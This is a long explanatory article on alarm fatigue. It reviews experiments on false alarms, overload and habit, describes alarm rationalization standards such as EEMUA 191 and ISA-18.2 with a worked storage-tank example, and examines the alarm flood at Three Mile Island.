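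People can also notice an alarm but decide from experience that it is probably false. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which most of the 138 students answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The students were doing a demanding task that required coordination, and the alarms combined colored lights with cockpit sounds of low, medium or high urgency.

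Matching is a reasonable reaction to false alarms, but not the best one. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true, a person can't tell which, and missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. Someone who matches, answering a random 75 percent of alarms, is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 25 percent of alarms are true, ignoring them all is right 75 percent of the time, and matching is again right 62.5 percent of the time. The calculation changes if a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted check.

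In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested a wider range of predictive values. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm flagged faulty containers. When the alarm sounded, it was right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the student's group. In every group, it caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of sound ones. The researchers changed its predictive value by changing how many containers were faulty. Students earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

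By the second half of the experiment, students answered only about 16 percent of alarms when 10 percent were true, and nearly all alarms when 70 or 90 percent were true. On average, the students with the less accurate alarms seemed to match their response rate to the share of true alarms, but most of the 56 students didn't do this individually, since 35 either answered at least 90 percent of their alarms or ignored at least 90 percent. A team that answers half its alarms may therefore consist of people who each answer half, or of some who answer everything and others who answer nothing. Individual records are needed to tell which.

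Of the 35 students whose alarms were right at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms. When fewer than half the alarms were right, ignoring them earned the most points and left more time for ordering supplies. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a sensible response to an unreliable alarm, although it is dangerous if the alarm is warning of a gas leak.

The second experiment, with another 80 students, differed only in that they could check an alarm by opening an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. The check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. Students checked almost every alarm, even when 90 percent were false. Manzey and colleagues had expected them to check mostly when an alarm was about as likely to be true as false. In the two groups with the least accurate alarms, only two of 32 students ignored more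 than half of them, and nobody ignored 90 percent.

So whether people ignore an alarm that is nearly always wrong, as the earlier experiments suggested they might, depends partly on whether they can easily check it. In the third experiment, the check took about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of their alarms. Checking slowed their work, though. Students whose alarms were right at most half the time placed about 75 orders when they couldn't check and 61 when they could.

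If discounting is the cause, the two remedies are to make more of the alarms true or to give people a quick way to check them. A new look or sound probably won't help for long.

### The missing cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

These experiments used students, who risked only losing points. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect among professionals, in which false alerts lead people to neglect true ones, and didn't find one. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may be about to come too close together, at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false. Controllers at the facilities with the highest false alert rates didn't miss more true alerts or respond later, and their aircraft didn't lose safe separation more often.

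The controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They could see the aircraft on radar, much as the students in Manzey's second experiment could look at the container, so they didn't have to judge an alert by how often earlier ones had been right. This suggests that false alarms do less damage where people can check for danger themselves. It could also explain why nurses in the Philadelphia video study responded quickly to the rare actionable alarms but took longer to respond to many others.

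However, the controllers may not have been heeding the alerts. Wickens and colleagues counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response, but a controller who ignored alerts and watched the radar closely would also change the path. The results do show that aircraft were no less safe where more alerts were false, which matters most, but they don't show what would happen if a controller missed a conflict on the radar and had only the alert to go on. Five facilities is also a small sample for detecting a trend.

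Other research on American air traffic control found more useless alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in en route centers were nuisances, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief.

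An alert may go unanswered because the controller has already dealt with the problem. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes nuisance alerts that persist after a controller has acted, because the software has not recognized the solution. Counting these as ignored alarms would make an attentive controller look fatigued.

### Compliance and reliance

False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm is sounding. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on without checking while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance. Even if burnt toast often sets off a fire alarm, people can trust its silence as long as it never misses a fire.

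Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

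| Alarm | Average time to report a failure when the alarm was right |
|---|---|
| None (comparable trials) | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms, no misses | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses, no false alarms | 0.37 seconds |

The alarm that often gave false warnings was right 56 percent of the time, yet students who had it responded more slowly than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 93 percent of its true alarms, so counting answered alarms would have revealed little wrong. The delay suggests they checked the gauge before agreeing. Even so, they accepted 35 percent of the false alarms.

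The false alarms also reduced reliance. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so people could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the target whenever the alarm was silent. But they controlled the target worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even in trials when no alarm sounded, which implies that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable and stop distinguishing between its two kinds of error.

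Later studies disagree about this. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) also found that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. But in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students trusted the alarm's silence about equally whether it gave many false alarms or few. Manzey and colleagues recorded whether students acted when the light was green, while Dixon and colleagues measured performance on another task, which suffers even if people only glance at the gauge. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

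Someone who measures only response rates to alarms can miss part of the harm. Staff who distrust an alarm may answer it every time and still lose hours to double-checking.

### Overload

Someone can notice and believe every alarm and still not have time to respond to them all. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation, overload, against desensitization, their term for a decline in response from repeated exposure. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians' software produced about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

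Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues. But the chance of acceptance was 30 percent lower with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

The 30 percent figure is about what we would expect if clinicians had time for a fixed number of reminders per visit. The typical clinician received 3.2 per visit and accepted 19 percent of them, or about 0.6. With one more reminder per visit and a 30 percent lower acceptance rate, the clinician would still accept about 0.6.

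The effect of repetition is harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues classed it as overload, because sorting useless reminders from useful ones takes effort. But it fits learned discounting at least as well, because a clinician who has already rejected a reminder for a patient has good reason to expect the next one to be useless too. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88 percent of later repeats, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted the first.

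Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, the opposite of what overload should cause. Ancker and colleagues suspected that an unmeasured difference between patients explained this, such as how many drugs they took. Differences like this could also explain the study's other associations, since it compared clinicians with one another and did not test what happens when a clinic removes reminders.

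Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to look for desensitization. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, which recommended flu shots for patients over 65. As the season went on, these patients were probably more likely to have had the shot elsewhere. The researchers concluded that their data did not support desensitization.

That is real evidence against habituation in ordinary work, but it doesn't rule habituation out. Clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one probably looked much like the rest, and they may have ignored it from the first day. Monthly acceptance rates also wouldn't show a decline as fast as the one in the brain scans, where activity fell by the second showing. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients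 for a clinical trial fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

The wider evidence on alert volume is mixed too. In Baseman and colleagues' trial of public health messages, each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41 percent. But an influential review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

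Overload may do much of its harm by making people discount alarms more. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Bliss and Dunn in which a heavier workload from other tasks strengthened the cry-wolf effect. In Manzey's own experiments, students had stayed willing to check alarms when the procedure took longer, but in the fourth experiment their willingness depended on how much other work they had. A quick way to check alarms is therefore a weaker remedy on a ward where staff are too busy to spend even eight seconds on a check.

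If overload is the cause, the remedy is to send each person fewer alarms or to add staff. Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with repeats for the same patient, which made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts. A lower override rate afterwards doesn't by itself show that people are responding differently. In one hospital, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93 percent to 86 percent after the hospital removed irrelevant ones. If half the alerts had been irrelevant and pharmacists had overridden all of them, removing them would have produced exactly this fall even if pharmacists treated the remaining alerts the same as before.

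### Habit

Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. Habituation weakens attention to a signal. A habit is a learned action that a cue sets off, such as clicking "OK" when a box appears. It forms because the action has worked before. In this example, clicking made the box disappear and let the person get back to work.

There is less evidence for habit, partly because researchers have often described automatic dismissal as habituation. In a review of earlier work, Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. The others may have stopped looking at the message, which would be habituation, or they may have dismissed the box automatically before reading it, which would be habit.

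Two other experiments in the review point more clearly to habit. Sunshine and colleagues found that people remembered how they had responded to earlier security warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the risk was different. When Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón shuffled the positions of a warning's buttons, people ignored it less often in risky situations. Moving the buttons disrupts a practiced click but also makes the warning look different, so this experiment can't fully separate the two explanations either. A test could separate them better by showing some users a new design with the buttons in their usual places, and others the old design with the buttons moved.

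Time pressure seems to make people act out of habit. Ancker and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians who were short of time mishandled some drug alerts because they acted automatically.

When people dismiss an alarm out of habit, the remedy is to change what they have to do to dismiss it, for example by moving the button or asking them to pick the specific risk from a list. This is most relevant where one click dismisses an alert, as with security warnings and the approval prompts of AI agents. But it also makes every false alarm take longer to dismiss. If staff were dismissing alarms because they had correctly judged them useless, the extra step will only slow them down.

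### Telling the causes apart

Interviews are an easy place to start. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff mentioned irrelevant alerts, bad timing, time pressure and too much information, often in combination. One clinician described how an alert that appears when someone opens a patient's chart interrupts what they came to do. Another said of the hospital's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". That person might report little fatigue on a questionnaire while ignoring every alert. People can tell an interviewer that they are busy or distrust an alarm, but they are bad at noticing their own habituation and habits, which work largely outside awareness.

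Response data can fill the gap if they cover the same people under different conditions. Comparing responses to the first, second and tenth showing of an alarm, and again after a few days off, can show the effect of repetition. Comparing each person's responses to alarms that are often true and alarms that rarely are can show the effect of predictive value. Comparing busy and quiet hours can show the effect of workload, though patients and visitors also differ between them. Measuring the effect of appearance requires an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the staff get a new design for at least several weeks. It also helps to record whether people could see the problem without the alarm, as the air traffic controllers could.

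The table shows the effects each cause should have if it acts alone. The entries are predictions from the mechanisms, and researchers have tested only some of them. Real systems will often show a mixture of effects, and then it makes sense to treat the largest one first.

| Cause | Response as the alarm repeats | Response when more alarms are true | Response when workload rises | Response after a change in appearance | Remedy, and when it would fail |
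|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Drops within a few showings and partly recovers after a break | Stays weak if the alarm is just as frequent | Changes little | Recovers, then declines more slowly if the look keeps changing | Vary the look or show the alarm less often. Fails if people notice the alarm but don't believe it. |
| Learned discounting | Drops as people experience false alarms | Rises once people have seen the improvement | Drops if people no longer have time to check | Changes little, or recovers only briefly | Make more alarms true or provide a quick check. Fails if people have no time to answer even the true ones. |
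| Overload | Changes little if the pace is steady | Changes little if the number of alarms stays the same | Drops, then recovers in quiet periods | Changes little | Send each person fewer alarms or add staff. Adding staff fails if people ignore alarms even when they have time. |
| Habit | Dismissals become faster and more uniform | Changes little at first | Wrong dismissals increase | Changes little if the same action still dismisses the alarm | Change the action that dismisses the alarm. Fails if people dismiss it after judging it useless. |

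## Deciding which alarms should exist

Removing alarms that need no action helps both people who have learned to discount alarms and people who have too many to answer. Refineries, chemical plants and pipelines use a formal method for this called alarm rationalization. A team reviews each alarm, decides whether it should exist, and records its limit, priority and what the operator should do when it sounds.

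Plants need these reviews because alarms are easy to create. In older control rooms, each alarm was a light on a panel with its own wiring, and engineers who wanted a new one often had to give up an old one. Computerized control systems removed that limit in the 1980s. An engineer could add an alarm by typing in a value, and some installers set alarms at 20 and 80 percent of every instrument's range out of habit.

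### The standards

Most plants that rationalize their alarms follow one of three closely related documents. The oldest is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published this guide in 1999 and released the fourth edition in November 2024. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. Its international counterpart is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), known as IEC 62682.

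The IEC adapted the first edition of its standard from ISA's 2009 standard, and the second edition made only minor technical changes, based on ISA's 2016 revision. EEMUA's latest edition also aligned its terms with the standards, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). So the procedure is much the same whichever document a plant uses.

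### The procedure

1. Write an alarm philosophy. This document defines what counts as an alarm, who is responsible for the system, and how the team will set limits and priorities. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) warns that plants without a clear one tend to end up with inconsistent priorities, and with separate alarms for a problem and its effects.
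2. List every alarm. An existing plant can export the list from its control system, although the list often won't show why anyone created each alarm.
3. For each alarm, write down the cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the action the operator should take, and the time available.
4. Delete the alarm if there is no action to take. The control system can still log the event. HPOG's *Alarm handling* also suggests asking whether the control system should take the action instead of the operator.
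5. Set the limit, and add a deadband or delay if the alarm would otherwise switch on and off repeatedly. The limit has to leave the operator enough time to act.
6. Assign a priority based on how bad the consequence is and how soon the operator must act.
7. Record the reasons for each decision. Under IEC 62682, plants have to document the information behind each alarm's design, and ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries* explains that people who later want to change the alarm need it to spot hazardous side effects.
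8. Control later changes, so that nobody can add, remove or alter an alarm without approval.

Deciding which alarms should exist takes a facilitator and a team that includes operators and people with other kinds of expertise. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing the proposed changes against alarms from the past month or year to see how many would still have sounded.

A full review takes a lot of work, so the team at an existing plant can start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that sound often and unnecessarily. If the alarm rate is still too high after they fix those, or if far too many alarms have a high priority, the IChemE Safety Centre recommends reviewing the whole list.

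### A tank with seven alarms

Suppose a storage tank overflows at 10 meters. The control system normally stops filling it at 8.0 meters, using gauge A. If that fails, a separate switch shuts off the inflow at 9.6 meters. A second gauge, B, also measures the level. Another switch stops the outlet pump at 0.7 meters, before it can run dry. The level rises or falls by at most 2 centimeters a minute.

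The tank has seven alarms, all rated high priority. The team asks what the operator should do about each:

| Existing alarm | Operator's action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Filling has started | None | Delete, but keep in the event log |
| Gauge A reaches 8.0 m | None, since filling normally stops here | Delete |
| Gauge A reaches 9.0 m | Close the inlet valve from the control room | Keep |
| Gauge B reaches 9.0 m | Same as for gauge A | Replace with an alarm for when the gauges differ by 20 cm |
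| Gauge A reaches 9.4 m | Same as at 9.0 m | Replace with an alarm at 9.7 m on gauge B, which means the automatic shutoff has failed |
| Gauge A falls to 1.5 m | Switch to another tank | Keep |
| Gauge A falls to 0.8 m | Same as at 1.5 m | Delete |

The team then sets priorities with a small matrix. EEMUA 191 includes a priority matrix among its example methods, but each plant has to choose its own categories. This one uses the time left before the operator must start to act:

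| Consequence | More than 30 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: small loss of product | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious: equipment damage or an unplanned shutdown | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: injury or a large spill | Medium | High | High |

At 9.0 meters, the level is 60 centimeters below the automatic shutoff, which gives the operator 30 minutes. Closing the valve takes one minute, which leaves 29 to decide. At 9.7 meters, the tank will overflow in 15 minutes. Someone now has to walk out and close a valve by hand, which takes eight minutes and leaves seven to decide.

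| Remaining alarm | Consequence of ignoring it | Time left to start acting | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level above 9.7 m | Spill (severe) | 7 minutes | High |
| Level above 9.0 m | Automatic shutoff interrupts the plant upstream (serious) | 29 minutes | Medium |
| Level below 1.5 m | Pump stops and the plant downstream loses its supply (serious) | 35 minutes | Low |
| Gauges differ by 20 cm | Filling continues to the automatic shutoff (serious) | More than an hour | Low |

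These priorities assume that the automatic protection works until there is evidence that it has failed. If the team assumed it would always fail, ignoring a gauge mismatch could lead to a spill, so that alarm would move up to medium priority. The alarm philosophy should specify which assumption to use, or two teams at the same plant will give similar alarms different priorities.

Before the review, every normal filling set off two alarms that needed no action, and an overfilled tank could set off five in total. Now a normal filling sets off none. An overfilled tank sets off one, followed by a second only if neither the operator nor the shutoff stops the flow.

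Alarm priorities are useful only if people respond differently to each one. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a particle detector's cooling system in which critical alarms notify staff at any hour, while non-critical alarms that occur at night wait until business hours.

### Deadbands and delays

An alarm that repeatedly switches on and off is called a chattering alarm. Chattering can happen whenever a reading hovers near the limit. Suppose ripples in the tank move the gauge reading up and down by 2 centimeters every 10 seconds. If the average level stays at 9.00 meters, the reading crosses the limit six times a minute, and the operator gets 60 alarms in ten minutes about a single condition.

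A deadband is a gap between the reading that turns an alarm on and the reading that turns it off. With a deadband of 5 centimeters, the alarm turns on at 9.00 meters but doesn't turn off until the reading drops below 8.95. A delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time, such as 30 seconds. Here is how each would work:

| Setting | Alarms if the average level stays at 9.00 m for ten minutes | Alarms as the level rises steadily past 9.00 m | Warning time lost |
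|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | About 12 | None |
| 5 cm deadband | 1 | 1 | None |
| 30-second delay | 0 | 1 | About 2.5 minutes |

The 30-second delay postpones the alarm by much more than 30 seconds. Without it, the alarm first sounds when the top of a ripple reaches the 9.00-meter limit, at an average level of 8.98 meters. With it, the reading must stay above the limit for 30 seconds, so even the bottom of each ripple must be higher than 9.00 meters. That happens at an average level of 9.02 meters, two minutes later, and the 30 seconds can't run out before then.

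Losing 2.5 of 29 minutes at the 9.0-meter alarm is probably acceptable. At the 9.7-meter alarm, the same delay would use up more than a third of the seven minutes available, so a deadband makes more sense there. But with a deadband, the operator gets no new alarm if the level drops to 8.96 meters and rises again. A deadband also doesn't prevent alarms from brief false spikes in the reading, which a delay would filter out.

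The same tradeoff appears with software that detects slugs, surges of liquid that disrupt the flow from oil wells. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes a rule that raises an alert only after several positive readings in a row, typically two to four when readings come every five minutes. If the rule requires four, the alert comes 15 minutes after the first positive reading.

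Much shorter delays can help in hospitals, where many alarms last only seconds. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites research in an intensive care unit where a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50 percent and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67 percent.

Chattering can also mean that a sensor is faulty. Until someone repairs it, the operator can shelve the alarm, which hides it temporarily. The system should bring the alarm back after a set time, in case everyone forgets about it.

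### How many alarms are acceptable

IChemE Safety Centre collects the usual benchmarks from the three documents. They apply to one operator's console in a large plant with a central control room:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
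| Alarms active for more than about 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure given |

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, fewer than the 187 audible alarms a day from a single occupied bed in the San Francisco intensive care units.

The benchmark alarm rates date from EEMUA's first edition in 1999. The target average of one alarm per ten minutes was ambitious, because a survey by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had found an average of about five. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target by assuming that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. The peak benchmark of ten alarms in ten minutes rests on a different assumption, since it allows only one minute per alarm.

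Evidence for the one-minute figure came after the benchmark. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier analysis of videos of operators handling emergencies in a training simulator. The analysis estimated that operators spent an average of 49 seconds on each alarm. If operators should be busy for no more than 80 percent of the time, each alarm needs about 61 seconds (49 / 0.8), which allows roughly ten alarms in ten minutes.

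Averages like this hide large differences between alarms. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, points out that operators can handle several alarms about stopped pumps in ten minutes, because they only have to restart the pump or start the spare. But a high tank level can have many causes, so an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour.

At Louisiana State University, Uhack (2010) tested the benchmarks by having 39 volunteers run a simulated pipeline (*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators*). According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the volunteers were students and each run lasted ten minutes. Response times were about the same with one, two, five or ten alarms, but significantly longer with 20.

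In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long runs with 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. At 30, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, but the operators needed almost 26 seconds for each, so they could handle only about 23 of every 30 and low-priority alarms began to pile up.

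Chemical Processing concludes that the benchmarks are conservative. That seems right for the peak of ten alarms in ten minutes, at least when operators have no other duties, as in these experiments. But no participant worked longer than an hour at a time, so the results don't show that someone could handle that rate throughout a 12-hour shift, which would be 720 alarms.

The experiments offer little direct support for the average of one alarm per ten minutes, since the students did just as well with ten alarms in that time. The better argument for a low average is that operators have other work and a stable plant shouldn't produce many problems that need their attention. The benchmark also covers only the number of alarms, so a plant could meet it with 144 a day that aren't worth answering.

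There is even less evidence for the 80/15/5 split. Buddaraju's operators received alarms in those proportions, whereas Uhack's students received equal numbers of each priority. But the two groups also differed in experience and alarm rates, so comparing them can't show which split is better. Keeping high-priority alarms rare is sensible, but the 5 percent figure is a rule of thumb.

### Results from plants

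Reising and Montgomery compared 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America, with the EEMUA benchmarks. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third averaged less than one, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. The peak benchmark was much harder to meet, and only two consoles came close. At least one ten-minute period brought more than 100 alarms on 24 of the consoles.

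These consoles were probably better than average, because the companies had data more readily available for their better ones. But the averages included shutdowns and emergencies, whereas the benchmark of one alarm per ten minutes is for normal operation.

Consoles with more thorough rationalization had lower alarm rates, after statistical adjustment for other differences. So did consoles where staff more often identified the most frequent alarms. But alarm rates were higher where staff checked the average rate more often. Reising and Montgomery took this to mean that monitoring isn't enough unless someone acts on the results. Staff may also monitor a console more closely when it is already having problems.

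The model explained only about half of the variation in alarm rates, and the researchers chose its variables from 14 candidates, which is a lot for 37 consoles. Some of its patterns may therefore be due to chance.

Four sites also described the results of improving their alarms. At Site D, rationalization reduced the average alarm rate by about 33 percent, even though it increased the number of configured alarms by nearly 20 percent. This is possible because the load depends mostly on how often alarms sound, not on how many exist.

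Site D then reviewed its most frequent alarms every month. By the third year, operators were getting only about 6 percent of the original number of alarms. Rationalization had removed 33 percent of the original number, and about another 61 percent went away while the monthly reviews were running.

Site C had been rationalizing alarms for ten years and still had high alarm rates. It cut those rates by about 75 percent in six months once it began routinely monitoring and fixing its most frequent alarms. Site B cut its rate by nearly 40 percent with one review of its worst alarms, before it had started rationalization. Most of its fixes involved duplicate alarms and messages about noncritical changes.

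At Site A, two older units with little or no rationalization had up to seven times as many alarms as two newer, fully rationalized ones, even though one month of the newer units' data included a complete shutdown. The newer units' equipment may also be more reliable, which could explain part of the difference.

Reising and Montgomery recommend that a site with limited resources start by fixing its most frequent alarms. The sites' results support this if the aim is to reduce the number of alarms quickly. But these were success stories that companies volunteered, and they had no comparison groups. The companies reported how many alarms sounded, but not whether operators responded better to those that remained.

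### Do operators perform better with fewer alarms?

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports the best test of alarm reduction, which used professional nuclear operators in a full simulator at Halden, Norway. Six two-person crews each completed 16 trials with different alarm displays and levels of reduction. Software removed either nuisance alarms alone, which cut the total by about 50 percent, or both nuisance and redundant alarms, which cut it by about 75 percent.

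The operators preferred the greatest alarm reduction, but it had little effect on how well they ran the plant. The researchers suggested that this was because the alarm systems were already well designed and operators could get information from other displays. The experiment also left little room for improvement, since every crew detected the problems and handled them effectively with or without the reduction.

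Earlier studies that the Commission reviewed had mixed results. Two found no effect on performance. In a third, an improved alarm system didn't help operators notice the first fault sooner, but it did help them notice a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. A fourth found that operators missed half as many unusual alarms when the system hid the alarms that normally accompany a shutdown.

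These experiments tested software that hides alarms as conditions change, not permanent deletion of alarms. They also lasted hours or days, so they couldn't show whether operators would regain trust in their alarms after months with fewer pointless ones. The evidence that rationalization reduces workload is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents.

### What goes wrong

Teams often give too many alarms a high priority. Each decision can seem prudent because nobody wants to be responsible for underrating a hazard, but operators then can't tell which alarm to answer first. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which exploded in 1994, most of the 2,040 alarms had a high priority even though many were only informative, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. A matrix helps because the team must justify a high priority by consequence and time.

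Another common mistake is to add an alarm after every incident, because a new alarm is an easy way to show that management has acted and one more seems harmless. If 200 new alarms each sounded once a week, they would add about 29 a day, a fifth of the 144 that an operator should get. Each proposed alarm should go through the same review as the old ones, and if nobody can name an action for the operator to take, the incident needs a different fix.

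After rationalization, the alarm rate can rise again as sensors wear out, engineers replace equipment, and people change limits, yet some plants treat rationalization as a one-time project. A rule quoted in Pipeline Performance Group's *Alarm Management Plan Effectiveness* (2019) requires American pipeline companies to review their alarm management plans at least once every calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months. Reviewing the most frequent alarms every month, as Site D did, would catch a faulty sensor much sooner.

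The most dangerous mistake is removing an alarm that someone later needs. In the tank example, the 9.0-meter alarm on gauge B looked like a duplicate. If the team had simply deleted it and gauge A had stuck at 7 meters, nobody would have received a warning until the level reached 9.7 meters, after the automatic shutoff had failed. The new alarm for mismatched gauges would sound at 7.2 meters, more than two hours before the tank could overflow.

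Such failures do happen with tanks. exida's *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer* describes an accident that could have been prevented if a high-level switch had alerted the operator or shut off the flow as designed.

Testing a deletion against past alarms won't reveal this kind of risk if the dangerous event has never happened at the plant. The team also needs to check the plant's hazard studies and, for each remaining sensor, ask what would warn the operator if it failed. Operators at Halden didn't identify any important information that the software had removed, but they still wanted to be able to look up the hidden alarms. After the Milford Haven explosion, HSE recommended that a plant's ultimate safety shouldn't depend on an operator's response to an alarm, so the tank needs its automatic shutoff however good its alarms are.

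## Handling many alarms at once in an emergency

One breakdown at a plant can set off hundreds of alarms, even if every alarm has a good reason to exist. When a pump stops, the temperatures, pressures and levels that depended on its flow pass their limits one after another. Each alarm may be correct, but they arrive faster than anyone can read them. This is an alarm flood, which engineers commonly define as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

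### The first hours at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the water around the core got hotter and expanded, raising its pressure. A relief valve opened, as intended, to lower the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. Five seconds later, the pressure had dropped enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

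A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so the core has to stay under water. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped through the relief valve and through piping the operators were using to drain what they thought was excess water. Closing a backup valve would have stopped the leak at the relief valve, but nobody closed it until 6:22 a.m. By then the top of the core had overheated.

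When the accident at Three Mile Island began, two operators were in the control room, and about 100 alarms went off within minutes. The presidential commission that investigated, often called the Kemeny Commission, found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms. One of the operators, Craig Faust, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind events, and at one point it jammed and lost information.

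Meanwhile, there were several signs that the reactor was losing water:

| Time | Sign | How the operators took it |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Pressure fell while the water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor | They thought there was too much water and cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 |
| 4:11 a.m. | An alarm signaled high water in the reactor building's sump | They didn't recognize it as a sign of a leak |
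| 4:20 a.m. | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal because steam was displacing water in the core | They didn't recognize what this meant |
| Shortly after 5:00 a.m. | The main coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam as well as water | They feared damage and turned the pumps off |

Of these alarms, the sump alarm is the most likely to have been missed among the others. But soon afterwards, someone phoned the control room to report more than six feet of water in the sump. An operator confirmed it on the computer and recommended turning off the sump pumps because he didn't know where the water was coming from. So the operators knew about the water within 39 minutes and still didn't conclude that the reactor was leaking. Missing information wasn't their only problem, though fewer alarms might have given them more time to think about the water.

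### Warnings that were already on

A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Engineers call an alarm that stays on for a long time a standing alarm. Having more than 20 alarms active for over a day is poor by the usual benchmarks. It is unclear from the testimony how long each light had been on, but when so many were lit at any time, a light was weak evidence that something had just gone wrong.

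An alarm flood hides information during an emergency. Standing alarms do harm long before one, because staff learn from them that they can safely leave a warning alone. They also make a flood harder to read, because an operator has to remember which lights were already on.

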